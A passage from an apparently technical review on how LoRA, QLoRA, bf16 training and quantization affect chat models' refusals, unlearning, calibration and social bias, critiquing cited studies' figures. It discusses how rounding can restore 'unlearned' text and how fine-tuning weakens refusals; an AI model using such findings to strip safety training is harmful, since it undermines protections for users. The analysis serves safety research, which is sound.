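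LoRA should cover all the linear layers, at ranks such as 1, 16 and 256. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) recommends tuning the learning rate before other settings and tuning it again after raising the rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) suggests that with one way of initialising and scaling the adapter, a good rate for LoRA may carry over to full fine-tuning. That could reduce the compute needed for the search, but the experimenters should still tune each method separately, choosing the rates by task performance without looking at the safety results.

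The experimenters would save many checkpoints from each run and plot harmful compliance against task accuracy, as Biderman and colleagues did for forgetting. They would then compare the methods at equal accuracy instead of after equal numbers of epochs. If about 15 percent of replies are harmful, testing 2,000 requests gives each rate a standard error of about 0.8 points. They would also need to repeat the runs with several random seeds. Even with 15 seeds per method, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reported an interval of 1.17 to 2.95 points, which left unclear whether the difference was above or below the study's 2-point margin. The experimenters should also test every checkpoint for over-refusal and coherence, and have people check a sample of the judge's labels.

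Two further tests could separate the effect of the update's rank from that of its size. The first is to keep only the 16 strongest directions of the full fine-tuning update. If the resulting model had learned the task and lost as many refusals as the fully fine-tuned one, a rank limit of 16 would offer little protection. The second is to shrink the full update to the size of LoRA's and check whether the difference in refusals remains.

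If, on most tasks, LoRA models comply with fewer harmful requests than fully fine-tuned models of equal accuracy, then LoRA protects safety training. If the two methods produce similar compliance rates at equal accuracy, LoRA's apparent protection comes from learning less. The answer could also differ between tasks, as it did for forgetting in code and mathematics. To compare the methods for teaching safety, experimenters would match models on how often they refuse harmful requests, then compare their reasoning, knowledge and refusals of harmless requests.

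## Fine-tuning on 4-bit weights, and when rounding erases a learned change

People who lack the memory to train a 16-bit model often train an adapter on a 4-bit copy. The adapter may learn to offset part of the copy's rounding error, and quantizing the model again later may erase part of what the adapter learned. Some researchers argue that rounding tends to undo safety training in general, because that training changed the weights by less than a quantization step.

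### How QLoRA trains on rounded weights

QLoRA stores the frozen base model in the NF4 format, whose sixteen levels each represent about the same number of weights if the weights follow a bell curve. Storing the scales in 8 bits reduces their size from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight. These savings let Dettmers and colleagues fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

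During training, a layer with rounding error E computes

(W + E)x + (α/r)BAx

To update B and A, the software computes how the loss depends on this layer's output. It works backwards through the later layers, multiplying by their weights, which also contain rounding errors. Rounding therefore affects both the output that the adapter has to correct and the direction of each correction.

Because the rounding error E is present throughout training, the adapter can learn to partly compensate for it. If E resembles random noise in a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the best rank-16 approximation captures less than 2 percent of its squared size. But the adapter needs to offset only the part of the error that hurts the model's predictions on the training data, which may take only a few directions. If the data contain no refusals, the training loss does not reward restoring a refusal margin that rounding has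 lowered.

### Running, merging and rounding again

Users can run a finished QLoRA adapter in several ways, which produce different models:

| Use of the adapter | Resulting weights | 4-bit rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Run beside the 4-bit base | W + E + BA | the same as in training |
| Merged into the expanded 4-bit weights, kept in 16 bits | W + E + BA | nearly the same as in training |
| Merged into the original 16-bit weights | W + BA | none |
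| Merged into the original, then rounded | W + BA + E′ | new |

(The table leaves out the constant α/r.) Merging the adapter into the original weights removes the rounding error, but the adapter was trained with that error present. Suppose rounding raised a refusal margin from 1.0 to 1.6, and training brought it back to 1.0. To first order, the adapter lowers the margin by 0.6, so merging it into the original weights leaves a margin of only 0.4. If rounding had instead lowered the margin and training had raised it again, the merged model would refuse more firmly than the model the user trained.

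Rounding the merged weights produces a new error, E′, which the adapter wasn't trained to offset. A safety test of the adapter on its 4-bit base therefore doesn't cover a merged copy, even if that copy is also 4-bit.

### What rounding does to a small change

Let d be the change that training makes to one weight and s the quantizer's step, with d smaller than s. The rounded weight moves to a new level only if the change carries the original weight across the midpoint between two levels. If the weights are spread evenly between midpoints, a share d/s of them cross, and each crossing moves the rounded weight by a full step. The average change is

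(d/s) × s = d

So rounding preserves the change on average but concentrates it in a few weights. Chance decides which weights those are, and this adds noise with a variance per weight of

s²(d/s) − d² = d(s − d)

With the 4-bit step of 0.008 from the earlier example, a learned change of 0.0002 moves only 2.5 percent of the weights. In a row of 4096 weights, about 102 move by 0.008 each. If every input is 1 and every change has the same sign, the output changes by 0.82, as it would without rounding. The rounding noise is √4096 × √(0.0002 × 0.0078), or about 0.08, so the change in output is about ten times the noise.

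If the signs of the changes are instead unrelated to the inputs, the changes sum to only √4096 × 0.0002, or about 0.013, which is well below the noise of 0.08. An 8-bit quantizer does better because its step is about 0.0005, so over 40 percent of the weights round to a different value and the noise falls to about 0.015.

Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the changes' effects on the output mostly add up for prompts like the training examples. For prompts that have little in common with those examples, the effects are closer to random and more of them cancel. Rounding should therefore damage refusals of requests like those in the safety data less than refusals of unfamiliar ones.

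The calculation assumes that the weights start evenly spread between the levels. If they start exactly on the levels, none is near a midpoint, so rounding erases every change smaller than half a step.

### Lost updates in bf16

Training in bf16 has this problem at every step, because a weight stored in bf16 always sits on a bf16 level. Near 0.05 the levels are 0.00024 apart. An update of 0.00001 is much smaller than half that distance, so the weight rounds back to its old value. Even a thousand such updates, which should add up to 0.01, leave the weight unchanged.

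Training software usually avoids this by keeping a second copy of the weights in 32 bits. The updates build up there, and after 13 of them the bf16 weight moves to the next level. Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up with a probability equal to the update divided by the spacing, here about 4 percent, so that the average change equals the update.

Not all software takes these precautions. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning models that control robots. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe trained bf16 weights without a 32-bit copy. Singh checked one such model every 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 and found that 79 to 99 percent of the updates had no effect on the stored weights. In a larger model trained at a low learning rate, adding the 32-bit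 copy raised the success rate on robot tasks from 5.1 to 80.9 percent. The training loss fell both with and without the copy, so it did not clearly reveal the problem. At the default learning rate, ten times higher, the copy raised success only from 89.0 to 97.7 percent.

Even with a 32-bit copy, few bf16 weights change at any one step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that over 99.4 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's bf16 weights stayed the same from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. The small updates accumulated in the 32-bit copy and appeared in the bf16 weights later. Converting a finished model can also lose changes. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) finds that exporting models whose weights take only three values to bf16 can undo most of what training at a low learning rate changed.

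A chat model that someone fully fine-tunes in pure bf16 may keep its refusals because rounding erased most of the weight updates. Adapters are less vulnerable to this because their entries start small and their learning rates are higher. In the five codebases where Singh found adapters stored in bf16, nearly all updates as large as the learning rate would survive. A study that used such software to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning could therefore make full fine-tuning look safer than it is.

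### Rounding a tuned model back to its release format

In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that quantization pulls tuned models back towards their base. In their example, training raises a base weight from 5.0 to 5.3, and rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 5, erasing the learned change. But this base weight is already a whole number. If training instead raised a weight from 5.3 to 5.6, the two values would round to 5 and 6, and rounding would more than triple the change.

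Their experiment has the same feature. They trained DeepSeek-V3 on a small set of dialogues in a distinctive style, then rounded it to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. On a scale from 0 to 2, the base model scored 0.215 for style and the tuned model 1.709. Rounding with a separate scaling factor for each block of weights cut the style score to 1.081, so 58 percent of the gain remained. The general ability score rose slightly, from 1.438 to 1.491, toward the base model's 1.501.

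DeepSeek had released the base model in FP8, and Yu and colleagues expanded it to bf16 before training. The base weights therefore started on FP8 levels, and rounding was likely to erase small changes. This may be why one scale per channel, which fits the original levels less closely, preserved 74 percent of the gain. It may also explain why the style score fell as low as 0.260, almost to the base model's, when Yu and colleagues searched for the block scales that best reproduced the tuned weights. However, a similar search with one scale per channel lowered the score to 0.440, which the position of the original levels doesn't readily explain.

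OpenAI's gpt-oss provides a more direct test, because it was released in MXFP4 and one of the tests concerned refusals. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) reports results for the 20-billion-parameter version on multilingual reasoning and on FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The table gives the pass rates.

| Version | FalseReject | Multilingual reasoning |
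|---|---|---|
| Original, MXFP4 | 30% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned in bf16 | 98% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned, then rounded to MXFP4 | 59% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained further with QAT in MXFP4 | 97% | 100% |

Plain rounding removed 57 percent of the gain on harmless requests but only 12 percent of the gain in multilingual reasoning. MXFP4 scales are powers of two, so a small change to a block of weights usually doesn't change the levels those weights can be rounded to. Rounding then erases any change smaller than half the gap between neighboring levels. The gain that survived probably came from larger changes, or from the parts of the model that gpt-oss keeps at higher precision.

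In this case the model went back to refusing more. A developer who fine-tuned a 4-bit release to refuse new kinds of request and then rounded it again could lose those refusals in the same way.

### Removed knowledge that comes back

The best-known evidence that rounding can undo training comes from unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to remove particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove BBC news articles from one model and the Harry Potter novels from another. Some of their methods train the model to predict the unwanted text badly while penalizing damage to its other knowledge. They measured what was left by giving the model the opening of a passage and scoring how closely its continuation matched the real text. The table shows one method's results on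 the novels.

| Model | Memorised text, full precision | Memorised text, 4-bit | Other knowledge, full precision | Other knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

At full precision, the unlearned model reproduced no more of the novels than a model never trained on them, but after 4-bit rounding it reproduced nearly as much as a 4-bit copy of the original model. Rounding to 8 bits left the score at 12.4. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ brought back about as much text as round-to-nearest did.

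Zhang and colleagues report that models retained on average 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. These averages cover only the methods that protect other knowledge. Among the methods without this protection, the one that trained hardest against the unwanted text kept it out after rounding, but it had also destroyed the model's other knowledge.

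The two percentages have different baselines. For the method in the table, Zhang and colleagues report 13 percent, which is 13.0 divided by the original's 99.8, and 89 percent, which is 75.6 divided by the 4-bit original's 85.3. Repeating this calculation with the memorisation scores of all four protected methods on both datasets gives averages of about 10 and 80 percent, so the headline figures must include other measures as well. Against the full-precision original, the second average would be about 56 percent, which is still a large recovery but well below 83.

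According to Zhang and colleagues, unlearning changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values. As derived above, even a tiny change can survive rounding if it moves a weight across a midpoint, so their claim that a change must exceed the step size is too strict. Still, the 4-bit unlearned model scored almost the same as the 4-bit original on both the novels and other knowledge, so most of the effect of unlearning did disappear.

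One possible reason is that the changes resembled the random-sign case, in which rounding noise is larger than the learned effect. Weight storage could also have contributed. Without a 32-bit copy of the weights, an update of 0.00001 can register in bf16 only in weights smaller than about 0.004. Zhang and colleagues describe a quantizer with a level at zero, and if its step is 0.008, all weights that small round to zero both before and after the update. The changes that bf16 preserved would then be concentrated in the weights where 4-bit rounding is most likely to erase them.

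Adding random noise the size of the rounding error to the full-precision unlearned model would help separate these explanations. If the noise brought the novels back, unlearning would be fragile to any disturbance of that size. If only rounding did, the erasure of small changes would be the better explanation.

Larger changes seem to survive rounding better. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most closely tied to the unwanted text. For one method, this cut the 4-bit model's memorisation score from 66.0 to zero. With another method, however, the same approach reduced the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates the changes in a few layers, and measures the share of edited weights that end up on a different 4-bit level.

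Researchers disagree about whether LoRA helps here. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes LoRA because adapters tolerate higher learning rates, which can produce larger changes. Yu and colleagues list LoRA among the methods whose changes are small and therefore vulnerable to rounding. Either can be true, because the size of the merged update depends on the learning rate and α.

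### Whether rounding undoes safety training

A safety-trained model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the knowledge, just as the unlearned models still contained the text of the novels. If 4-bit rounding can make those models output the text again, it might also make a safety-trained model answer requests it used to refuse.

However, unlearning is designed to change a model as little as possible. Unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or lower and add penalties for changing anything else. Safety training, by contrast, is usually part of a much larger programme that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) measured how many weights kept the same bf16 value after different kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6 to 18.8 percent of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent. If rounding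 does erase safety training, refusals learned through reinforcement learning are probably more at risk than those learned from example replies.

Most chat models that people round to 4 bits began as 16-bit base models, whose weights were not on 4-bit levels. Rounding such a chat model adds noise but shouldn't systematically move its weights back to the base model's values. Yu and colleagues' experiment and the gpt-oss results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary 4-bit copies.

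The two clear shifts that Kaya found after rounding went in opposite directions, with Llama-3.2-3B refusing more. If rounding always undid safety training, 4-bit copies would consistently comply more. Supporters of the claim could reply that Llama instead lost some of its training to stop refusing harmless requests, and the gpt-oss results show that this can happen. But if a shift in either direction counts as support, the claim predicts nothing unless someone specifies in advance which stage of training rounding will undo.

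Anyone with the weights of both the base and the chat model could test the claim directly. Let D be the chat weights minus the base weights, and E the chat model's rounding error. Then compute

⟨E, D⟩ / ⟨D, D⟩

If rounding returned every weight to its base value, E would equal −D and the ratio would be −1. If the rounding error is unrelated to what the model learned, the ratio should be close to zero. Calculating the ratio separately for each stage of training would show whether rounding undoes one stage more than another. A ratio near zero would rule out a general return to the base model, but it would not show that refusals are intact, since unrelated noise can also turn refusals into compliance.

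### Safety after QLoRA and quantization-aware training

Dettmers and colleagues, who introduced QLoRA, found that it matched 16-bit LoRA and full fine-tuning on tests of language understanding, instruction following and general knowledge. They didn't compare how often the resulting models refused harmful requests, so their results don't show that QLoRA preserves safety training.

Unlike QLoRA, QAT can change the rounded weights themselves. The software keeps a high-precision copy of each weight, rounds it for the forward pass, and applies the updates to the copy. Because the output of rounding is constant between midpoints, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and wouldn't update the copy. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it had a slope of one when calculating the gradient. Small updates then accumulate in the copy until the weight crosses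 a midpoint and rounds to a new level, which later training steps use.

QAT could protect refusals by training the model to refuse despite its rounding error, but the first results were poor. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) reports that Kharinaev and colleagues found models trained with QLoRA, or with QAT using the straight-through estimator, to be less safe than models rounded after training, and sometimes less safe than models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Both methods train the model on additional data, which can weaken refusals by itself, so the comparison doesn't show that low-bit training was the cause.

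Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a clue in *Q-resafe*, because they varied the number of bits. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary, harmless conversations with either QLoRA or LLM-QAT, a QAT method that trains all the weights. The original model's attack success rate was 0.3 percent. The table gives the rates after training, as percentages.

| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
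|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |

Most of the safety loss at 4 and 8 bits probably came from the fine-tuning rather than the rounding. At 4 bits the QLoRA model is far less safe than the original, and Chen and colleagues conclude that QLoRA sacrifices safety for usefulness. The 8-bit model is almost as unsafe, although an 8-bit quantizer's steps are about 17 times smaller. If 4-bit rounding had caused most of the damage, the 8-bit model should have been much safer. Gemma-7B's rate similarly rose from 9.2 percent to 37.1 percent with 8-bit QLoRA and 39.4 percent with 4-bit. Rounding seems to contribute much more at 2 and 3 bits.

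A 16-bit LoRA model trained on the same conversations would settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include one. Still, a large loss doesn't require 4-bit weights. In Qi, Zeng and colleagues' experiment, 16-bit LoRA on other harmless data also weakened this model's refusals considerably.

Chen and colleagues also attribute LLM-QAT's better results to the fact that it trains all the weights instead of a small adapter. The two methods differ in other ways, including how they quantize the model, so the comparison is weak evidence that full fine-tuning is safer than LoRA.

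Le did include a 16-bit control, using LoRA to train both the 16-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat and a GPTQ copy of it on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 89.4 percent for the 16-bit model and 83.7 percent for the quantized one, and their average harmfulness scores were 4.82 and 4.80 out of 5. Starting from the quantized model didn't increase harmfulness, but the harmful examples had removed most of the refusals in both models, which left little room for rounding to do further damage. The same comparison with only harmless data would be more informative, and it would need several training runs for each model.

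*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* concludes the opposite, that quantized models lose substantially more safety during fine-tuning than full-precision ones. It attributes this to rounding error, which first shifts the model's safety behaviour and then distorts the path that training takes. Both effects are plausible because QLoRA starts training from W + E and calculates every gradient with rounded weights. They would also be easier to detect with milder training data than Le's. It is less clear that they are large at 4 bits, because Chen and colleagues' 8-bit and 4-bit results are so close.

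### Models trained or released in low precision

More developers now account for low precision during training instead of rounding afterwards. In the gpt-oss experiment, quantization-aware training (QAT) preserved nearly all of the fine-tuned behaviour in MXFP4. NVIDIA recommends expanding gpt-oss to bf16 for the initial fine-tuning and then applying QAT, because fine-tuning directly in MXFP4 has not yet proved stable.

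Reinforcement learning can also run on rounded weights. *QATFactory* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with and without rounding. After ordinary training in bf16, the model averaged 52.1 percent on five tests, and rounding it to NVFP4 lowered the average to 48.1 percent. Training with NVFP4 weights from the start of reinforcement learning gave 50.8 percent.

Quantization-aware distillation trains a rounded model to imitate the outputs of its 16-bit original. NVIDIA used it to make an NVFP4 version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and found that it consistently outperformed plain rounding on agent tests. The method looks promising for preserving refusals if the training text includes harmful requests, because the original's replies to them could serve as training targets. The agent results don't show whether the refusals survived.

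No published study appears to compare how a model trained or released in FP8, MXFP4, NVFP4 or 4-bit integers and an otherwise identical 16-bit model respond to harmful requests. Outsiders can't create the missing 16-bit model by expanding a released one to bf16, because that only stores the same rounded values in a larger format. A developer would have to run the safety training twice from the same starting point and on the same data, once with rounded weights and once in 16 bits. Without such a pair, the refusal rate of a model like gpt-oss or Kimi K3 can't show whether low-precision training made it more or less safe.

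## Calibration, bias and other behaviour beyond refusal

Developers also train chat models to express suitable confidence, avoid stereotypes and tell the truth. If the earlier account of margins holds for these behaviours too, rounding should change many individual answers, mostly those the model was unsure about, but change the averages much less. Confidence needs separate treatment because it can change even when every answer stays the same.

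### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. Most studies take confidence to be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, not what it writes about its own certainty. To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

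ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 90 percent confidence and 40 with 60 percent confidence. It gets 48 of the first group right (80 percent) and 26 of the second (65 percent). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 74 questions right. If it had been 74 percent confident in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

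### How confidence can change when accuracy doesn't

When a model chooses between two answers whose logits differ by a margin of m, the preferred answer has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m). A margin of 2 gives 88 percent confidence. If rounding shrank every margin by a fifth, this one would fall to 1.6 and the confidence to 83 percent, but no answer would change.

Random noise, by contrast, raises average confidence in close decisions and slightly lowers it at wider margins. Suppose two answers are tied, so that the model is 50 percent confident and right half the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 breaks the tie and raises the model's confidence to about 60 percent on average, but the model is still right only half the time. At a margin of 2, the same noise lowers average confidence by about one point. A rounded model's average confidence can therefore stay nearly the same while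 its closest decisions become overconfident.

Fine-tuning can also change confidence because the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, keeps falling after the model has learned to choose that answer. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Several epochs on a small dataset can therefore widen margins that already favoured the correct answer. If margins on new questions also double from 2 to 4, confidence rises from 88 to 98 percent. If the model is still right 88 percent of the time, its ECE on those questions rises from zero to 0.10. This can happen with LoRA or full fine-tuning, since the argument doesn't depend on rank.

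### Confidence in quantized models

Early results suggested that quantization harms calibration. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 report by Proskurina and colleagues that 4-bit GPTQ lowered models' confidence in the correct answer and raised calibration error. The effects were largest on examples where the original model was already unsure.

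Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found smaller and less consistent effects. They tested five models of up to 7 billion weights in 16 bits, 8 bits and NF4, using a variant of ECE whose bins all hold the same number of answers. Calibration error rose or stayed the same in two Qwen2.5 models, tended to fall in Mistral-7B, and rose in some cases and fell in others in 4-bit Llama-2-7B. On a test of recognising toxic comments, the 4-bit Llama's accuracy fell by 14 percent and its average confidence by 13 percent. A model can therefore get noticeably worse at a task but stay about as well calibrated if its confidence falls too.

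In *Bits or permutations?*, a model's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. Rounding the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 4 bits cut its accuracy from 49.4 to 35.1 percent and raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0.33. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 68 percent both before and after rounding.

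Much of that error came from a preference for particular answer letters, which became far stronger at 4 bits. Averaging the model's probabilities over four orders of the same options raised accuracy to 47.8 percent and cut the ECE to 0.09. The model still had useful information about the content of the answers, which testing with a single order had concealed.

The sample text that GPTQ and similar methods use can also affect a quantized model's confidence. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) compares several kinds of sample text. General web and Wikipedia text caused the largest average shifts in confidence, and none of the options prevented every kind of damage.

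It also measures confidence on right and wrong answers separately, because the average can stay the same while the gap between them changes. Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 questions, and rounding lowers its confidence by 3 points on those and raises it by 9 points on the other 25. Its average confidence is unchanged, but a user now has less reason to trust its confident answers.

This matters for systems that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested three models in 16, 8 and 4 bits and set the threshold separately at each precision. The risk of error stayed below the 10 percent target in every case, but the share of questions answered was more sensitive to rounding. A threshold chosen on the 16-bit model would not be guaranteed to keep the risk below the target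 on a 4-bit copy.

### Confidence after LoRA

Researchers often describe LoRA-tuned models as overconfident, especially after training on little data. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B's overconfidence was worst on WinoGrande-S, the smallest of the paper's common-sense datasets. This fits the argument about the training loss, since a model can learn a small dataset quickly and then keep widening its margins.

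Temperature scaling easily removes some of this error. It divides all the logits by one constant, which changes the model's confidence but not its top answer. In *C-LoRA* (2025), it lowered the ECE on WinoGrande-S from 7.16 to 4.00 percent for one version of an adapter designed to estimate its own uncertainty. A good part of that version's calibration error was therefore a uniform error in confidence. Another version of the same adapter didn't always improve with temperature scaling.

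Direct comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning give mixed results on calibration. *HypeLoRA* (2026) tested RoBERTa-large on several language-understanding tasks. LoRA was better calibrated on QNLI and MNLI, while full fine-tuning was better calibrated on SST-2 and RTE.

*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a large gap in favour of full fine-tuning when RoBERTa learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another:

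| Method | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.80 | 0.149 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.76 | 0.152 |

The rank-16 model would have been overconfident on average only if its accuracy was below 80 percent. It seems more likely that the model was underconfident, perhaps because LoRA had fitted the data less closely. The rank-4 model's expected calibration error was 0.289 on examples that human annotators disagreed about and 0.055 on clear ones. These figures come from one random seed. Both comparisons also used classifiers much smaller than today's chat models, so they are weak evidence about whether a LoRA-tuned assistant expresses doubt when it should.

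### Bias that flips in both directions

In the largest study of social bias after quantization, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made five quantized copies of each of ten chat models and tested them on about 85,000 questions from 13 datasets. Up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average bias score showed no significant change, as the margin account predicts.

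The 21 percent figure comes from a dataset of conversations in which Llama Guard judged the replies. A human annotator who checked Llama Guard on three other open-ended datasets confirmed only 64 percent of the changes it had flagged. The multiple-choice results are more reliable because they don't need a judge. On BBQ, which asks questions about social groups, and on a word-association test, 13 to 14 percent of answers flipped with no significant change in the average.

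Most of the answers that changed were ones the models had been unsure about. On BBQ, 21 percent of the most uncertain answers changed, compared with 6 percent of the most certain. On another dataset, the models were almost certain that the right answer was "can't tell", and under 1 percent of their answers changed.

To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues used LoRA to make Qwen2.5-0.5B either more or less certain about BBQ questions, merged the adapter and rounded the model to 4 bits. Rounding changed more of the less certain model's answers. They acknowledge that the training may have altered other things, but the result suggests that fine-tuning can make a model more or less resistant to later rounding, even if its answers before rounding are the same.

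After correction for multiple tests, 11.4 percent of the average scores had also changed significantly, some rising and others falling. The share was about 2 percent in 8-bit copies and 9 to 13 percent in 4-bit copies. Unlike with the reward models described earlier, larger models were not consistently more stable.

Hua and colleagues also argue that rounding affects social groups unequally even when averages are stable. The largest rise they report is 18.6 points, in biased answers about men, and the largest fall is 14.1 points, in biased answers about short people. They describe this as a gap of up to 33 points within one model, but the rise occurred in a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B and the fall in a copy of Qwen2.5-14B. In the same 0.5B copy, biased answers about women rose by 17.0 points, almost as much as those about men.

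Results within Qwen2.5-14B are better evidence that quantization affects groups unequally. Across its five quantized copies, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points, while those about Nigerians rose by 11.0. Unequal effects are likely, but their size is uncertain because these two groups had only 64 and 40 questions and stand out partly as the extremes among many groups.

### Fewer "unknown" answers

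Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, examined BBQ more closely, using 12,148 questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, so the correct reply is always "unknown". They ran each question five times on each of three models at each of five precisions, for a total of 911,100 records. They counted an item as newly biased if the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer in its five runs and the quantized copy gave it at least once.

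| Model | Newly biased at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |

According to the study's abstract, perplexity rose by less than 3 percent at 4 bits for all three models, but the detailed results show a rise that small only for Mistral. Phi's perplexity rose by 10.5 percent, which is enough for an ordinary quality check to detect.

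Rath and Maliakkal sampled the replies with some randomness, so rerunning the 16-bit model might also have produced a few "newly biased" items. The 8-bit copies, used as a rough control, suggest that chance accounts for less than one percent of items. At 3 bits, most of the changes were also too consistent to be stray samples. The 3-bit copy of Phi gave the stereotyped answer 19.5 percent of the time across all the items on which Phi had been unbiased. Those answers came from only 21.1 percent of the items, so the copy must have given the stereotyped answer in about 92 percent of runs on them.

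Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression makes models fall back on stereotypes learned in pretraining. Their averages over the three models don't support this. BBQ offers three options, so the share of answers that go against the stereotype is whatever remains after the other two:

| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Follows the stereotype | 17.5% | 24.2% |
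| Goes against the stereotype | 6.1% | 12.7% |

The answers that were no longer "unknown" split almost evenly between the two groups. BBQ's usual bias score for such questions, the stereotyped share minus the counter-stereotyped share, therefore barely changed, from 11.4 to 11.5 points. The models guessed more often without leaning further towards the stereotype. The extra guesses are still harmful, because each makes an unfounded claim about someone. They also resemble lost refusals, since the model answers when it should have held back.

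### Stereotypes in open-ended replies

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested what a model writes when asked to elaborate on a stereotype, which multiple-choice tests can't show. One set of prompts has 160 articles that open with a stereotype for the model to continue. The other has 320 requests for advice, stories and posts in eight languages. Two judge models recorded whether each reply endorsed the stereotype or rebutted it by challenging, correcting or declining it.

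The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model trained from Qwen. The table shows percentage-point changes from full precision on the articles, according to the main judge. "Continued articles" leaves out replies that only repeated the opening.

| Build | Measured bits per weight | Rebuttals, all replies | Rebuttals, continued articles | Endorsements, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
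| Qwen, "4-bit" | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Qwen, "3-bit" | 4.31 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemma, "3-bit" | 4.01 | +4.4 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| Qwen, "2-bit" | 2.79 | −24.8 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, lowest | 2.27 | −53.7 | −19.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma, "2-bit" | 2.22 | −27.6 | −27.5 | +16.9 |
| Bonsai, 1-bit | 1.13 | −28.4 | −25.0 | +20.4 |

Builds at 4 bits or more stayed close to the original. At 2.8 bits and below, builds rebutted the stereotype far less often, but for different reasons. The drop in Qwen's 2.79-bit build was mostly due to the 26 percent of its replies that only repeated the opening. Gemma's 2.22-bit build and Bonsai continued past the opening but endorsed the stereotype more often. The second judge's ratings also showed this increase for Bonsai, but the increase for Gemma was only 5.0 points.

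In the eight-language set, endorsements changed by less than 3 points at 4 bits and above. Each language's prompts concern a different nationality, so the results can't show whether rounding does more damage in some languages than in others. Native speakers haven't checked the labels for the seven non-English languages.

These findings don't conflict with the damage that Rath and Maliakkal found at 3 bits. Their 3-bit format uses about 3.5 bits per weight once the scales and minima are included, while Ferrara's "3-bit" builds use 4.01 and 4.31 because they keep some parts at higher precision. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits. Ferrara's models were also more than three times as large.

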